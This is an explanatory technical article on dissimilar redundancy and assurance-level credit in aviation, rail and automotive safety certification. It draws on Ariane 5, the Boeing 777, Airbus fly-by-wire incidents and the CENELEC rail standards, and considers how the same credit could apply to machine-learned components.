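# Dissimilar redundancy in safety certification and its application to machine-learning components

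## Redundancy, common failures and assurance levels

Dissimilar redundancy means giving one function to two or more channels that engineers have designed or built differently, so that one error is less likely to affect all of them. A channel is a path from input to output, usually a computer with its data feeds and the program it runs. Some railway and automotive systems use dissimilar redundancy, as do fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers and electrical signals connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. Under certification rules, a manufacturer who can show that two channels are independent may need to provide less evidence about each one. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether this allowance should extend to neural networks.

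Suppose two flight computers each calculate how far to move the elevator, the tail surface that pitches an aircraft up or down. If one computes 2 degrees and the other 14, comparing the results reveals a fault, and the system can disconnect both computers or hand over to a backup. But if both run the same program, and a mistake in it makes them both wrongly compute 14 degrees, the comparison detects no fault. Adding a third copy would not help, because it would also compute 14.

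### Random and systematic faults

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft system safety, defines redundancy as having more than one independent means of performing a function. Whether two copies of a computer are independent depends on the kind of fault.

Random faults are physical events, such as a part wearing out or a high-energy particle from space flipping a bit in memory. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes how three identical channels cope with a particle strike. The strike corrupts one channel, the other two still produce the same correct output, and a voter discards the output that differs. Daniels, a co-author of the aviation software standard DO-178C, also recalls that, as a second layer of defence, the Airbus A380's landing gear software kept three copies of all critical data, one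 with every bit inverted, and restored a corrupted copy from the others.

These defences can have gaps. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise without a pilot command, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred during a switchover between flight-control computers. Airbus (2025) announced a month later that intense solar radiation may corrupt flight-control data on this family of aircraft, and regulators ordered airlines to remove the newest version of the computer. Daniels suspects that this version added a function which the other channel did not cross-check, but calls that a guess. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists a malfunction of the computer only as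 a "possible contributing factor" in its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026).

A systematic fault is an error in specification, design, code or training that is present in every copy of a component. One such fault caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. According to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the rocket carried two units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the software failed to convert a value related to horizontal motion from one number format to another. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the hardware had broken and the backup would still work. But the backup had also stopped, because it ran the same software on the same flight. The rocket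 veered off course and broke up.

These units both stopped, whereas the imagined pair agreed on a wrong number, but the two failures have the same kind of cause. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several redundant channels fail from one shared cause. Lions described the outcome as the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units of equipment" and traced the shutdown rule to a culture within the Ariane programme of designing only against random hardware failures.

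A common-mode failure can also occur when a check meant to isolate one faulty computer shuts down all of them. In June 2020 an Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight computers as it touched down at Taipei. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, and shuts down if their results differ by more than a threshold. According to the Taiwanese investigators' findings, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, the two channels in the first computer were running out of step. Combined with the pilot's pedal movements, this pushed the difference in their rudder orders past the threshold. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, where the channels were also badly out of step. Daniels (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, explains that the paired channels had read different input values. The aircraft stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway,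 without ground spoilers, automatic braking or reverse thrust.

A little probability makes the difference between the two kinds of fault precise. For channels A and B,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}).$$

Suppose each channel has a $10^{-5}$ chance of failing in a given hour. The chance of losing both is $10^{-5}$ times the chance that the second channel fails when the first does. If the failures are independent, that second factor is also $10^{-5}$, and the chance of losing both is $10^{-10}$. If the channels are copies and the fault is in their common program, the same input triggers it in both, so the second factor is 1 and the pair is no better than a single channel. If one failure in a hundred also disables the other channel, the chance of losing both is about $10^{-7}$, a thousand times higher than if the failures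 were independent.

The FAA puts the burden of proving that failures are independent on the manufacturer. It counts failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other" as a single failure, and it does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

### Assurance levels in place of probabilities

Aviation regulators rank each type of system failure by its worst credible effect and set a tolerable frequency to match. The development assurance level (DAL), a grade of development rigour from A to E, follows the same ranking. The table gives the FAA's frequency limits beside the DAL that a function normally receives before any credit for the system's architecture.

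| Severity | Typical effect | Upper limit on average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | about $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | about $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about $10^{-3}$ | D |
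| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

Engineers can estimate a failure rate for a pump or a circuit board from wear, test results and service records. They have much less to work with for software, which does not wear out and, as Lions noted, "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". A faulty program fails whenever the triggering input and internal state occur, and works the rest of the time. Software does have a failure rate in the sense that those conditions occur with some frequency in service, but it is hard to show that the rate is small enough. A target of $10^{-9}$ per hour implies testing on the scale of a billion hours, which would take one computer more than 100,000 years.

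According to FAA guidance, exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Regulators therefore accept development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effect, the more rigorous that work has to be.

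Airbus once objected that assigning assurance levels is not a safety objective. EASA replied that, for development errors, the objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, for example level A. This is a convention, though one used for decades. Completing every activity that level A calls for does not demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, and a manufacturer cannot multiply two levels together as if they were probabilities.

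EASA's worst case for the suspect A320 computer was an uncommanded elevator movement that overloads the aircraft's structure. Such a failure would rank as catastrophic, so software that could cause it belongs at level A unless something else in the design prevents the outcome.

Rail and general industrial standards use safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A computer interlocking, which prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains, is typically SIL 4. Car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The ASIL depends on how badly a malfunction could injure people, how often the car is in situations where the malfunction would be dangerous, and whether the driver could still control the car. Unintended steering at motorway speed is commonly rated ASIL D.

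### Certification credit

Certification credit is a reduction in what a manufacturer must show for one component, granted because of another feature of the system. In civil aviation practice, for example, a main function at level A and a backup at only level C may together serve a level A purpose, provided the two are sufficiently independent (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*). The car industry's counterpart, ASIL decomposition, splits one safety requirement across independent elements that each meet a lower level.

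The saving can be large, since rigour at the top levels is expensive. It rests on the inference that if a manufacturer builds the channels differently, with two teams, two programming languages and two processors, they will not fail on the same input. Passengers' safety depends on avoiding such shared failures, which are called coincident failures. A reviewer can check project records before the system enters service to confirm that the channels were built differently, but coincident failures ought to be so rare that nobody has seen one.

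Dissimilarity protects only against mistakes made after the two developments separate, as the Ariane 5 failure shows. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements for the measuring units. A second team, writing its own program in another language, would have worked from the same document and had no warning of how large the horizontal value could become. Its program might still have survived, since the faulty conversion was one team's implementation choice. But both teams would have had the same gap in their specification and the same instruction to shut down after any error.

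### What changes with a learned component

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To build one that finds runways in camera images, engineers collect images, and people label each with the correct answer, such as the runway's outline. Training passes the images through the network, measures how far each output is from its label, and adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) writes the examples as pairs $(x_i, u_i)$ of an input and its label. Training searches for parameters $\theta$ that bring the function $h_\theta$ as close as possible to an unknown target function, which gives the right answer for every input. The developers then freeze the weights and install the network. The result is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and,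 in the usual certification proposals, no longer changes in service.

The developers also state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the component is meant to work. For the runway finder, these might be daylight, a minimum visibility and a list of airports.

The randomness in machine learning lies mostly in the training, although Delseny and colleagues, a working group from the aviation, rail and car industries, call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". Once frozen, a network and all its copies give essentially the same output for the same image each time. Misreading an image is therefore a systematic fault, and flying two copies of one network repeats the arrangement on Ariane 5. The misreading can also occur without anything breaking. Car engineers ran into this problem between 2016 and 2018 while revising their main safety standard, ISO 26262. That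 standard deals with malfunctions, so they needed a separate one for functions that work as built but still misjudge a situation.

Redundant networks therefore have to differ from each other to provide protection, but the established credit is hard to apply to them. For conventional software, assurance follows a chain from written requirements through design and code to tests, so a reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. No weight in a network corresponds to a requirement in that way, and nobody can specify in pixels what a runway looks like in every light. Delseny and colleagues point out that data essentially determine the behaviour of such a component, while the existing development standards do not cover collecting data, labelling them or training a model.

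Fenn and colleagues found in 2023 that engineers had no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance. They knew of one claim to have calculated such rates for an aviation application, but the details of the method were withheld. A learned component therefore has neither the failure rate used for hardware nor the assurance level used for software. Credit for redundancy lowers the assurance level a component must meet, but it is unclear what lowering it from A to C would mean for a network when nobody has settled what level A requires.

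It is also unclear which differences between networks should count as dissimilarity. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a trained model: the chosen family of functions may contain no good match for the target, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the search for weights may not find the best ones. Two teams that train different network designs on the same images vary the first and third sources but share the second. If no image shows a runway under snow, both networks lack that example, though they may still respond differently to snow. Only experiments on coincident failure can determine how often they do.

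There are four positions on whether two differently built neural networks should earn the certification credit that two differently built flight computers can earn. The first is that they should, because the rules give credit for independent development, and engineers can separate the development of two networks as well as that of two programs. The second, found in European aviation guidance, is to give no credit, so building a second, different network does not reduce what the developers must show for either. The third is to give credit only when the network works beside a conventional component. For instance, a simple monitor at level A can block the outputs of a more complex function at level C. The fourth, from automotive perception, is to give credit for separate sensors, because a camera and a radar respond to different physical properties of the scene and so are less likely to miss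 the same object.

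## How aviation rules credit dissimilar flight computers

To be certified in the United States, a large aeroplane must meet section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness rules, and the European rules have a section with the same number. Section 25.1309 requires that any catastrophic failure condition, such as losing all pitch control, be extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause it.

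The ban on single failures applies however reliable a component is. In its guidance, the FAA tells designers to assume that any one component will fail during a flight and to show that the aeroplane survives. Manufacturers may claim an exemption for failures that any knowledgeable and experienced person would agree will not happen, but they may not use a probability calculation to argue for it.

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operating life of every aeroplane of the type. The usual figure, about one in a billion flight hours, goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. It therefore allowed $10^{-7}$ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check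 that total was onerous, so the authority assumed that an aeroplane had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. It kept the $10^{-9}$ figure when it revised the section in 2024, in a final rule that also changed the rules on flight control systems (Federal Register, 2024). But a calculated $10^{-9}$ is not enough on its own if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA also offers the figure only for hazards whose rate engineers can control statistically, which excludes programming mistakes.

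Redundancy is the usual way to satisfy both requirements, but a backup that sits idle until the primary fails may already have failed without anyone noticing. The FAA calls this a latent failure. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must first show that further fault tolerance is impractical, and then limit the remaining risk. One accepted limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is present. The active channel may then fail no more than about once in a million hours, since $10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}$. If the active channel fails ten times as often, the chance that the backup has already failed must be ten times smaller.

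### Common mode analysis

All of these multiplications assume that the failures are independent. The FAA divides checking that assumption into three studies. Zonal safety analysis deals with equipment installed close together, where a leak or a chafed cable in one system could damage another. Particular risk analysis examines everything that an outside event, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, might damage. Common mode analysis covers what the other two leave out, including errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance.

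Engineers usually begin with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back to its causes. If losing elevator control requires both flight computers to fail, the tree joins the two failures with an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. In common mode analysis, engineers then check each AND gate for anything the two branches share. Two flight computers might share a cooling fan, an air-data sensor, a type of processor, a compiler or a requirements document. For each shared item, the engineers must redesign the system, add the shared cause to the tree, or show that it cannot make both computers fail.

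Suppose two computers each fail independently once in $10^5$ hours, and they share a cooling fan that fails once in $10^7$ hours and disables both when it does. The chance of losing both in an hour is then $10^{-10} + 10^{-7}$, which is almost exactly the failure rate of the fan. Making the computers more different would not reduce that chance, and the shared fan would violate the single-failure rule anyway.

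An analyst has no such number to put in the fault tree for a misread requirement. For shared errors of this kind, the rules rely instead on development assurance levels and a scheme for allocating them among the channels.

### How ARP4754 assigns levels

The scheme comes from ARP4754, an industry document that SAE International publishes in the United States and EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-79. The current revision is SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, this revision keeps the general principles for assigning levels, but the detailed procedure moved to a companion document, ARP4761A, or ED-135 in Europe. The procedure has its own appendix there, according to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*. Regulators have left this detail to industry. In comments published in EASA's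 *Appendix 1 to ED Decision 2017/015/R* (2017), Airbus agreed that official guidance could state the basic principle that development rigour should match the severity of the failure, and refer readers to the industry guidelines for the rest.

Fenn and colleagues recount that the original ARP4754 of 1996 listed architectures that could earn a lower assurance level, several of which relied on "dissimilar designs". The committee that revised it was unhappy with how engineers used the list. Steve Beland of Boeing presented the draft of the new scheme to an FAA conference. In *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, Beland (2008) reported that engineers had improperly tied probabilities to assurance levels and had trouble separating "independence" from "dissimilarity". The committee settled on independence, so a difference in design earns credit only for the errors it can prevent the designs from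 sharing.

The procedure starts from a list of failure conditions and their severities. For each condition, engineers find the functional failure sets, which are the minimal groups of functions or items whose failures together cause it. If any one member of a set keeps working, that set does not cause the condition. Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels* that these sets are the same as the minimal cut sets that engineers already extract from fault trees.

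Levels attach both to functions and to the hardware or software items that carry them out. A function, such as controlling pitch, receives a function development assurance level (FDAL), which governs the work on its requirements. An item, such as the program in one computer, receives an item development assurance level (IDAL). The scheme accordingly recognises two kinds of independence:

- **Functional independence** means that the members perform different functions and have different requirements. It protects against a mistake in a shared requirement and against two teams misreading that requirement in the same way.
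- **Item development independence**, which the 2008 draft called design independence, means that the members have different designs. It protects against errors in hardware or software design, in a programming language and in design tools.

Physical separation is useful against fire, but it does not affect the assurance level. Having separate people do the development and the checking does not affect it either.

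If a set has one member, or its members are not independent, every member needs the full level for the severity. If the members are independent, the manufacturer has two options. The table follows the draft Beland presented, and the revision published in 2010 includes the same options.

| Severity of the failure condition | No independence | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, others no lower than C | Two members at B, others no lower than C |
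| Hazardous | B | One member at B, others no lower than D | Two members at C, others no lower than D |
| Major | C | One member at C, others by their own effects | Two members at D, others by their own effects |
| Minor | D | One member at D, others by their own effects | Each member by its own effects |

"By their own effects" means that each member's level is set by the worst failure that an error in it could cause by itself. The same test applies in the catastrophic and hazardous rows, where levels C and D are only minimums. A backup that could cause a hazardous failure on its own needs level B, whatever it is paired with.

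Sorokos and colleagues express the rules numerically, numbering the levels from E = 0 to A = 4. For a failure condition at level $k$, either one member of the set must have at least level $k$, or two members must have at least $k-1$. In both cases, all other members must have at least $k-2$. No member can therefore drop more than two levels, a limit they describe as stricter than those in other standards.

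Engineers apply the table to functions if they can show functional independence, and to items if they can show item development independence. Systems often have only one of the two. Wheel brakes and thrust reversers both slow a landing aircraft, and engineers write different requirements for them, so the functions may be independent. But if both functions run on one computer, that computer has to meet the full level. Two flight computers that implement the same control laws can have independent designs, but they share one function and one set of requirements. For a catastrophic condition, that function stays at level A, and only the two computers can be assigned lower levels.

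Manufacturers also may not apply the table repeatedly to lower the levels, a temptation Beland mocked as "DALgebra". If A can be split into B and B, one B into B and D, and the other B into C and C, it would seem that items at B, D, C and C could together support a level A function. But anyone splitting a function further must stay in the row where they began. However many pieces a catastrophic function is split into, at least one must be at A or two at B.

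Certification authorities who read the draft worried that it was too generous. Beland replied that two level B items "don't easily make" a level A function, because defining the function and integrating the items must still be done at level A. Beland added that the committee did not mean to endorse N-version programming, in which several teams separately write programs from one specification and the system compares the results. The scheme gives credit for independence that a manufacturer can substantiate, and hiring a second team is not enough. The table does not depend on the technology inside an item, but European guidance does not allow this reduction in level for machine-learned items.

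### A worked allocation

An imaginary aircraft has a primary and a secondary computer, either of which can move the elevator. The computers have different processors and programs. Losing elevator control altogether is catastrophic, and it happens only if both computers fail, so the functional failure set is {primary, secondary}. The manufacturer can develop the primary at A and the secondary at C, or both at B. Sorokos and colleagues use an illustrative cost scale on which an item costs 50 at A, 40 at B and 20 at C. On that scale, the first option costs 70 and the second costs 80, so the manufacturer would choose the first.

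An elevator that moves hard over without a command can destroy the aircraft, just as a loss of control can. Either computer can cause this alone by sending a wrong order while it is in charge, so each computer is a failure set by itself and both go back to level A. The design gets credit for the second computer when the failure is a loss of output, but not when it is a wrong output, because nothing compares the two computers' outputs.

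The manufacturer can recover the credit by splitting each computer into a command channel, which drives the elevator, and a monitor channel, which checks the command channel, as on the A330 that landed at Taipei. For the elevator to move wrongly, the command channel must now make an error and the monitor channel in the same computer must fail to detect it. If $P_c$ and $P_m$ are the primary computer's command and monitor channels, and $S_c$ and $S_m$ are the secondary's, the sets for uncommanded movement are $\{P_c, P_m\}$ and $\{S_c, S_m\}$.

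The monitors also change the analysis of losing control, because a faulty monitor can shut down a healthy computer. A fault in either channel of the primary or secondary computer can shut that computer down. This adds four sets: $\{P_c, S_c\}$, $\{P_c, S_m\}$, $\{P_m, S_c\}$ and $\{P_m, S_m\}$. With the first two sets, these make up all six possible pairs of the four channels.

Every pair must therefore contain either two channels at B or better, or one at A and one at C or better. If any channel is at C, the other three must all be at A. The cheapest allocation is now four channels at B, which costs 160, against 170 for three at A and one at C. B-and-B has replaced A-and-C as the cheaper option because each channel belongs to several sets. Real systems have so many combinations that engineers have written software to search them, as Sorokos and colleagues did for a wheel brake system. *DALculus*,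 by Bieber, Delmas and Seguin, formalises the rules and presents a tool that checks or optimises an allocation.

The example also depends on all four channels having independent designs. If the same program ran in $P_c$ and $S_c$, one error could disable both, and that program would need level A. A manufacturer could instead write a single program to level A and copy it into all four channels. This would cost 50 on the same scale, less than a third of the cost of four separate programs at level B. So the credit lowers the cost of dissimilar channels but does not by itself make them cheaper than copies. Manufacturers who build several programs for one function generally do so to protect against an error that would disable every copy of a single program.

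### The Boeing 777

Boeing and Airbus designed their best-known fly-by-wire systems before the first ARP4754 appeared in 1996, so neither company could have used its tables. Both were trying to satisfy the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, but they disagreed about which parts of the system should be dissimilar.

Y. C. Yeh of Boeing described the 777's system in *Triple-triple redundant 777 primary flight computer* (1996). The aircraft has three primary flight computers with the same part number. Each contains three lanes, and each lane is a complete computer with its own processor and power supply. The lanes use processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, with a different compiler for each. A design error in one make of processor, or in its compiler, therefore affects one lane in every computer and leaves the other two unaffected.

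Within each computer, one lane issues commands while the other two check it, and if the commanding lane fails, another can take over. The three computers also exchange their proposed commands, and each selects the middle value. If the proposed elevator commands are 2.0, 2.1 and 14 degrees, the selected command is 2.1. An extreme value from one computer never reaches the elevator, and the system does not need to identify the faulty computer first.

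Boeing originally planned to go further by having three teams separately write the flight-control software in the programming language Ada, one version for each type of lane. According to the designers, the teams had to ask Boeing so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence lost. Each answer clarified the specification for all three teams, but also made them more likely to interpret it the same way. Boeing instead had one program written to the highest level of assurance and used the three compilers to translate it for the three processors. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found in laboratory work that separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict.

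All nine lanes of the 777 therefore run the same source code, so selecting the middle value gives no protection against a mistake in that code. Under the later scheme, the code is a functional failure set with one member. ARP4754 permits this at level A, although Beland noted that the authorities may then ask the manufacturer to prove that its development was rigorous enough.

Boeing also provided a simpler control path that bypasses the primary flight computers. Four units called actuator control electronics drive the control surfaces, and in a direct mode, which the pilots can select with a switch, they receive commands directly from the pilots' controls. This mode has none of the computers' protections against overstressing or stalling the aircraft, but it does not run the shared program either. The 777 therefore has dissimilar channels for basic control, one a sophisticated digital system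 and the other a plain electrical one. One reason to favour plain equipment here, according to Beland's slides, is that engineers may treat an item as level A without the usual development process if it is simple enough to test or analyse completely.

### The Airbus A320 family

Airbus kept the separately written software. *Airbus A320/A330/A340 Electrical Flight Controls* (Dominique Brière and Pascal Traverse, 1993) and *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Isabelle Lacaze and Jean Souyris, 2004) describe the arrangement. On the A320, two elevator-aileron computers and three spoiler-elevator computers control pitch and roll. Thomson-CSF built the elevator-aileron computers around a Motorola processor. The spoiler-elevator computers came from SFENA and Aerospatiale and used an Intel processor.

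Each computer has a command channel and a monitor channel that run different programs, as in the worked example. The two types of computer therefore use four programs in total, although Brière and Traverse remarked that one would have been enough. The two types also have different functional specifications, so they differ more than two computers built from the same specification would. The command and monitor channels of a single computer are more alike because they have to compute the same thing.

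The second elevator-aileron computer normally controls the elevators alone, without a vote among the computers. If it shuts down, the other elevator-aileron computer takes over, and after that a spoiler-elevator computer. If every computer fails, the pilots can still control the rudder and the trim of the horizontal tail mechanically.

Fenn and colleagues call this a backup parallel design and note that it depends on the active channel detecting that its own output is missing or wrong, suspending itself, and alerting the backup. On the 777, by contrast, the other two computers can override a wrong value immediately, unless they share the error. Boeing's arrangement protects well against a fault in one computer but relies on level A assurance for the shared program. Airbus accepted a short delay while a computer detects its own fault, in return for backups that do not run the faulty program.

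The later A330 has the same general arrangement, with three primary and two secondary computers of different designs.

### Taipei, June 2020

According to the Aviation Safety Network, the A330 that lost its three primary computers one after another at Taipei was China Airlines flight CI202, arriving from Shanghai with 76 passengers and 11 crew. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A330 registered B-18302 operated by China Airlines* records that the crew noticed that the spoilers, automatic brakes and reversers were not working, then applied full braking. Nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

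Having three primary computers gave almost no protection because they shared one design, and each in turn met the conditions that had stopped the one before it. A fault tree that multiplied three hardware failure rates would have given a tiny probability of losing all three. Engineers use common mode analysis to question that kind of calculation.

The two secondary computers kept running, so the pilots still had electrical control of the aircraft, as Airbus intended when it built a second type of computer. This single landing shows that the fault in the primaries did not carry over to the secondaries, but it is not enough to estimate how often other faults would also be confined to one type of computer.

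The secondary computers did not duplicate every function of the primaries. The ground spoilers, automatic brakes and reversers depended on a working primary computer. For the failure condition "no automatic help in stopping", the aircraft therefore had three computers of the same design and no dissimilar one, and the remaining defence was the pilots' own braking. A second design protects only the functions that engineers give it, so they have to work through the failure sets for each failure condition rather than once for the whole system.

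The event also shows that comparing channels can cause false alarms, since the primaries shut down over a timing difference although no computer had broken. Widening the threshold for disagreement prevents such alarms but lets larger real errors through before the monitor acts. The compromise gets harder as the channels become less alike, because two correct programs that use different methods will also disagree a little.

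### The A320 recall, late 2025

A JetBlue A320 pitched down in October 2025, which led to a recall of one version of the elevator-aileron computer. In late November, EASA issued an emergency order requiring airlines to replace or modify computers with software standard L104 before the next flight. For most aircraft, this meant going back to the previous standard, L103+. Airbus counted around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft and reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the work.

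Investigators have not established that the computer caused the event. If it did, radiation corrupted a value in one computer (a random fault), and that version of the computer failed to catch the error (a systematic fault). The aircraft carried two computers of that version. The second would still help if the particle had struck only the first, but both would be vulnerable to the same kind of upset.

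The spoiler-elevator computers came from another supplier, ran different software, and were not part of the recall. If both elevator-aileron computers had shut down, the spoiler-elevator computers could have controlled the aircraft. But a backup that takes over only after the active computer shuts down cannot prevent the uncommanded elevator movement that worried EASA if it occurs before the shutdown.

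The active computer itself has to protect against a wrong order, by using its monitor channel to check its command channel. Running different programs in those channels helps little if both accept the same corrupted value, so common mode analysis has to include the data that the channels share. The FAA's list of common causes includes sensors that feed several systems. Whatever the investigators conclude about the JetBlue flight, EASA did not treat the second type of computer as a reason to let the aircraft keep flying unmodified.

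## How rail and automotive standards credit diversity

Stopping the trains usually makes a railway safe. If two signalling computers produce different outputs, the system can set the signals to red without working out which output is correct. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its computers have to keep working through a fault.

The European rules for signalling electronics are in EN 50129, a standard from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. NEN, the Dutch standards body, published the 2018 edition as *Railway applications* (2018). CENELEC's new edition, *Railway Application* (2026), followed in May 2026, but its foreword does not list the rules on independence among the significant changes. National standards that conflict with the new edition can stay in force until May 2029.

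EN 50129 assigns each SIL a range of tolerable hazardous failure rates for a single function. SIL 4 covers rates from $10^{-9}$ up to $10^{-8}$ per hour, and the range for each lower level is ten times higher, so SIL 1 extends up to $10^{-5}$ per hour.

### Three routes to fail-safety

A SIL 3 or SIL 4 system must also stay safe after any single random hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible. EN 50129 offers three ways to achieve this.

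Inherent fail-safety relies on a single item that has no dangerous way to fail. The traditional example is the signalling relay. Current holds its contacts closed, and if the current stops, gravity opens them and the signal turns red. Designers must show that every credible failure of the item is harmless. They must also justify treating any other failure as not credible, for instance by choosing a contact material that cannot weld shut.

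In reactive fail-safety, a single item performs the function while a checker looks for faults and forces a safe state before a fault can do harm. For example, if a computer controls a relay that takes more than 100 milliseconds to respond, a checker that cuts off a wrong output within 100 milliseconds prevents the relay from moving. The checker counts as a second item and must be independent of the computer it checks.

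Composite fail-safety uses at least two items that perform the same function. The system takes a permissive action, such as clearing a signal for a train, only if enough of them agree. Designers must protect the items from each other and from shared outside influences. NEN covers insulation distances between circuits, interference between neighbouring wires, power supply voltages, temperature, and faulty data passing between items.

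The items must also find each other's faults quickly, because a second fault could otherwise arrive and match the first. If $\lambda$ is the failure rate of each of two identical items, and $T$ is the time the system takes to detect a fault and force a safe state, the rate of hazardous double failures is about

$$2\lambda^2 T.$$

In the standard's example, each item fails once in 10,000 hours and the system deals with a fault within an hour. The pair then fails dangerously about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ times per hour, which is in the SIL 3 range. To reach SIL 4, the system would have to detect the fault within half an hour. If nobody finds the fault until a maintenance visit after 1,000 hours, the rate rises to the order of $10^{-5}$ per hour, so the second item adds little protection.

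The formula is valid only if hazardous common causes are negligible, and engineers have to justify that assumption each time they use it.

### When rail allows a lower level

Under EN 50129, engineers may multiply the hardware failure rates of two identical channels, but each channel and its software must still meet the SIL of the whole function. For example, two copies of one program in a SIL 4 interlocking both need SIL 4 development. The standard does not require such channels to be independent against systematic faults, because the developers have already done the work needed for SIL 4.

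A manufacturer can use lower SILs only if it divides the protection between functions that are independent with respect to both random and systematic faults. Each function must be able to prevent the hazard alone, without relying on the other's output. The functions must use different functional approaches or different technology, and an analysis of common causes must show that nothing hazardous can disable both. The system must also detect a fault in either function and enforce a safe state in time.

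NEN gives the barriers and warning lights at a level crossing as an example of such a pair. If one fails, the other can still keep drivers off the track, though the two are not equally effective. Calculating a train's braking curve and issuing the brake command do not qualify, because stopping the train requires both. A control function and its own protection function do not qualify either.

The lower SIL applies only to the work done separately on each function. Work done before the functions divide, such as risk analysis and requirements, stays at the original SIL, as do integration and validation after the functions are recombined. A comparator that checks the two outputs against each other also keeps the original SIL. Aviation uses the same arrangement when a level A function relies on two level B items.

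The ELEKTRA interlocking, an older system, has two channels that work very differently. Alcatel Austria developed it with the Austrian railways, which began using it around 1990. One channel runs a conventional program that handles signallers' requests for routes. The other, known as a safety bag, stores the railway's safety rules as if-then statements and checks each proposed command against them. A command reaches the points or signals only if both channels accept it.

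The two programs therefore differ in language and method, so the same coding error is unlikely to appear in both. Both still depend on the same railway operating rules, so an omission in those rules could affect both. ELEKTRA is older than EN 50129, and it is debatable whether its channels would qualify for lower levels today. An assessor might treat the safety bag as the protection function of the first channel.

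### Diverse programming and artificial intelligence in rail software

A companion standard covers the software. Its 2011 edition was EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023. Both grade programming techniques for each SIL, and CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, gives these grades for three that bear on redundancy:

| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
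| Diverse programming (several versions from one specification) | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Safety bag | Recommended | Recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The grades for diverse programming are the same as in EN 50128. "Highly recommended" normally means that developers who leave out a technique must explain what they used instead. But CENELEC also lists approved combinations of techniques, which an assessor must accept if the developers applied them correctly. It lists two for software architecture at SIL 3 and 4. Only one includes diverse programming, so a manufacturer can build a SIL 4 interlocking with a single program by using the other. That combination relies on techniques such as error-detecting codes and defensive programming, in which the code checks its own data for implausible values.

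Diverse programming counts towards the measures a team needs for SIL 4, but it does not lower any version of the program below SIL 4.

An annex to CENELEC's EN 50716 warns that diverse versions "too often fail on the same inputs", even when they use different algorithms. As alternatives, it suggests using components with different designs or solving the problem in functionally different ways. It also states that "no effective method to assess the level of diversity is currently available" for any of these approaches.

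The entry on artificial intelligence has changed more. EN 50128 graded artificial intelligence "not recommended" for "fault correction", in which a program works out how to recover from a fault while the system is running. EN 50716 widened the entry to machine learning in general and kept the grade. Developers can still record a rationale for using machine learning and try to persuade the assessor, but neither approved combination includes it, so they cannot rely on automatic acceptance.

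CENELEC explains the grade by naming four problems that it is not yet confident anyone can solve:

- The training data must contain enough cases to make it unlikely that the system will meet a situation missing from them.
- Engineers cannot inspect the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of it their tests have covered.
- They also cannot easily confirm that the software has learned the correct function, because the reason for using machine learning is to handle cases nobody specified.
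- Small changes to an image can completely change how a network classifies it.

A second network would not remove these problems, but it could reduce their consequences if it failed on different images. An assessor would then need the measure of diversity that CENELEC considers unavailable.

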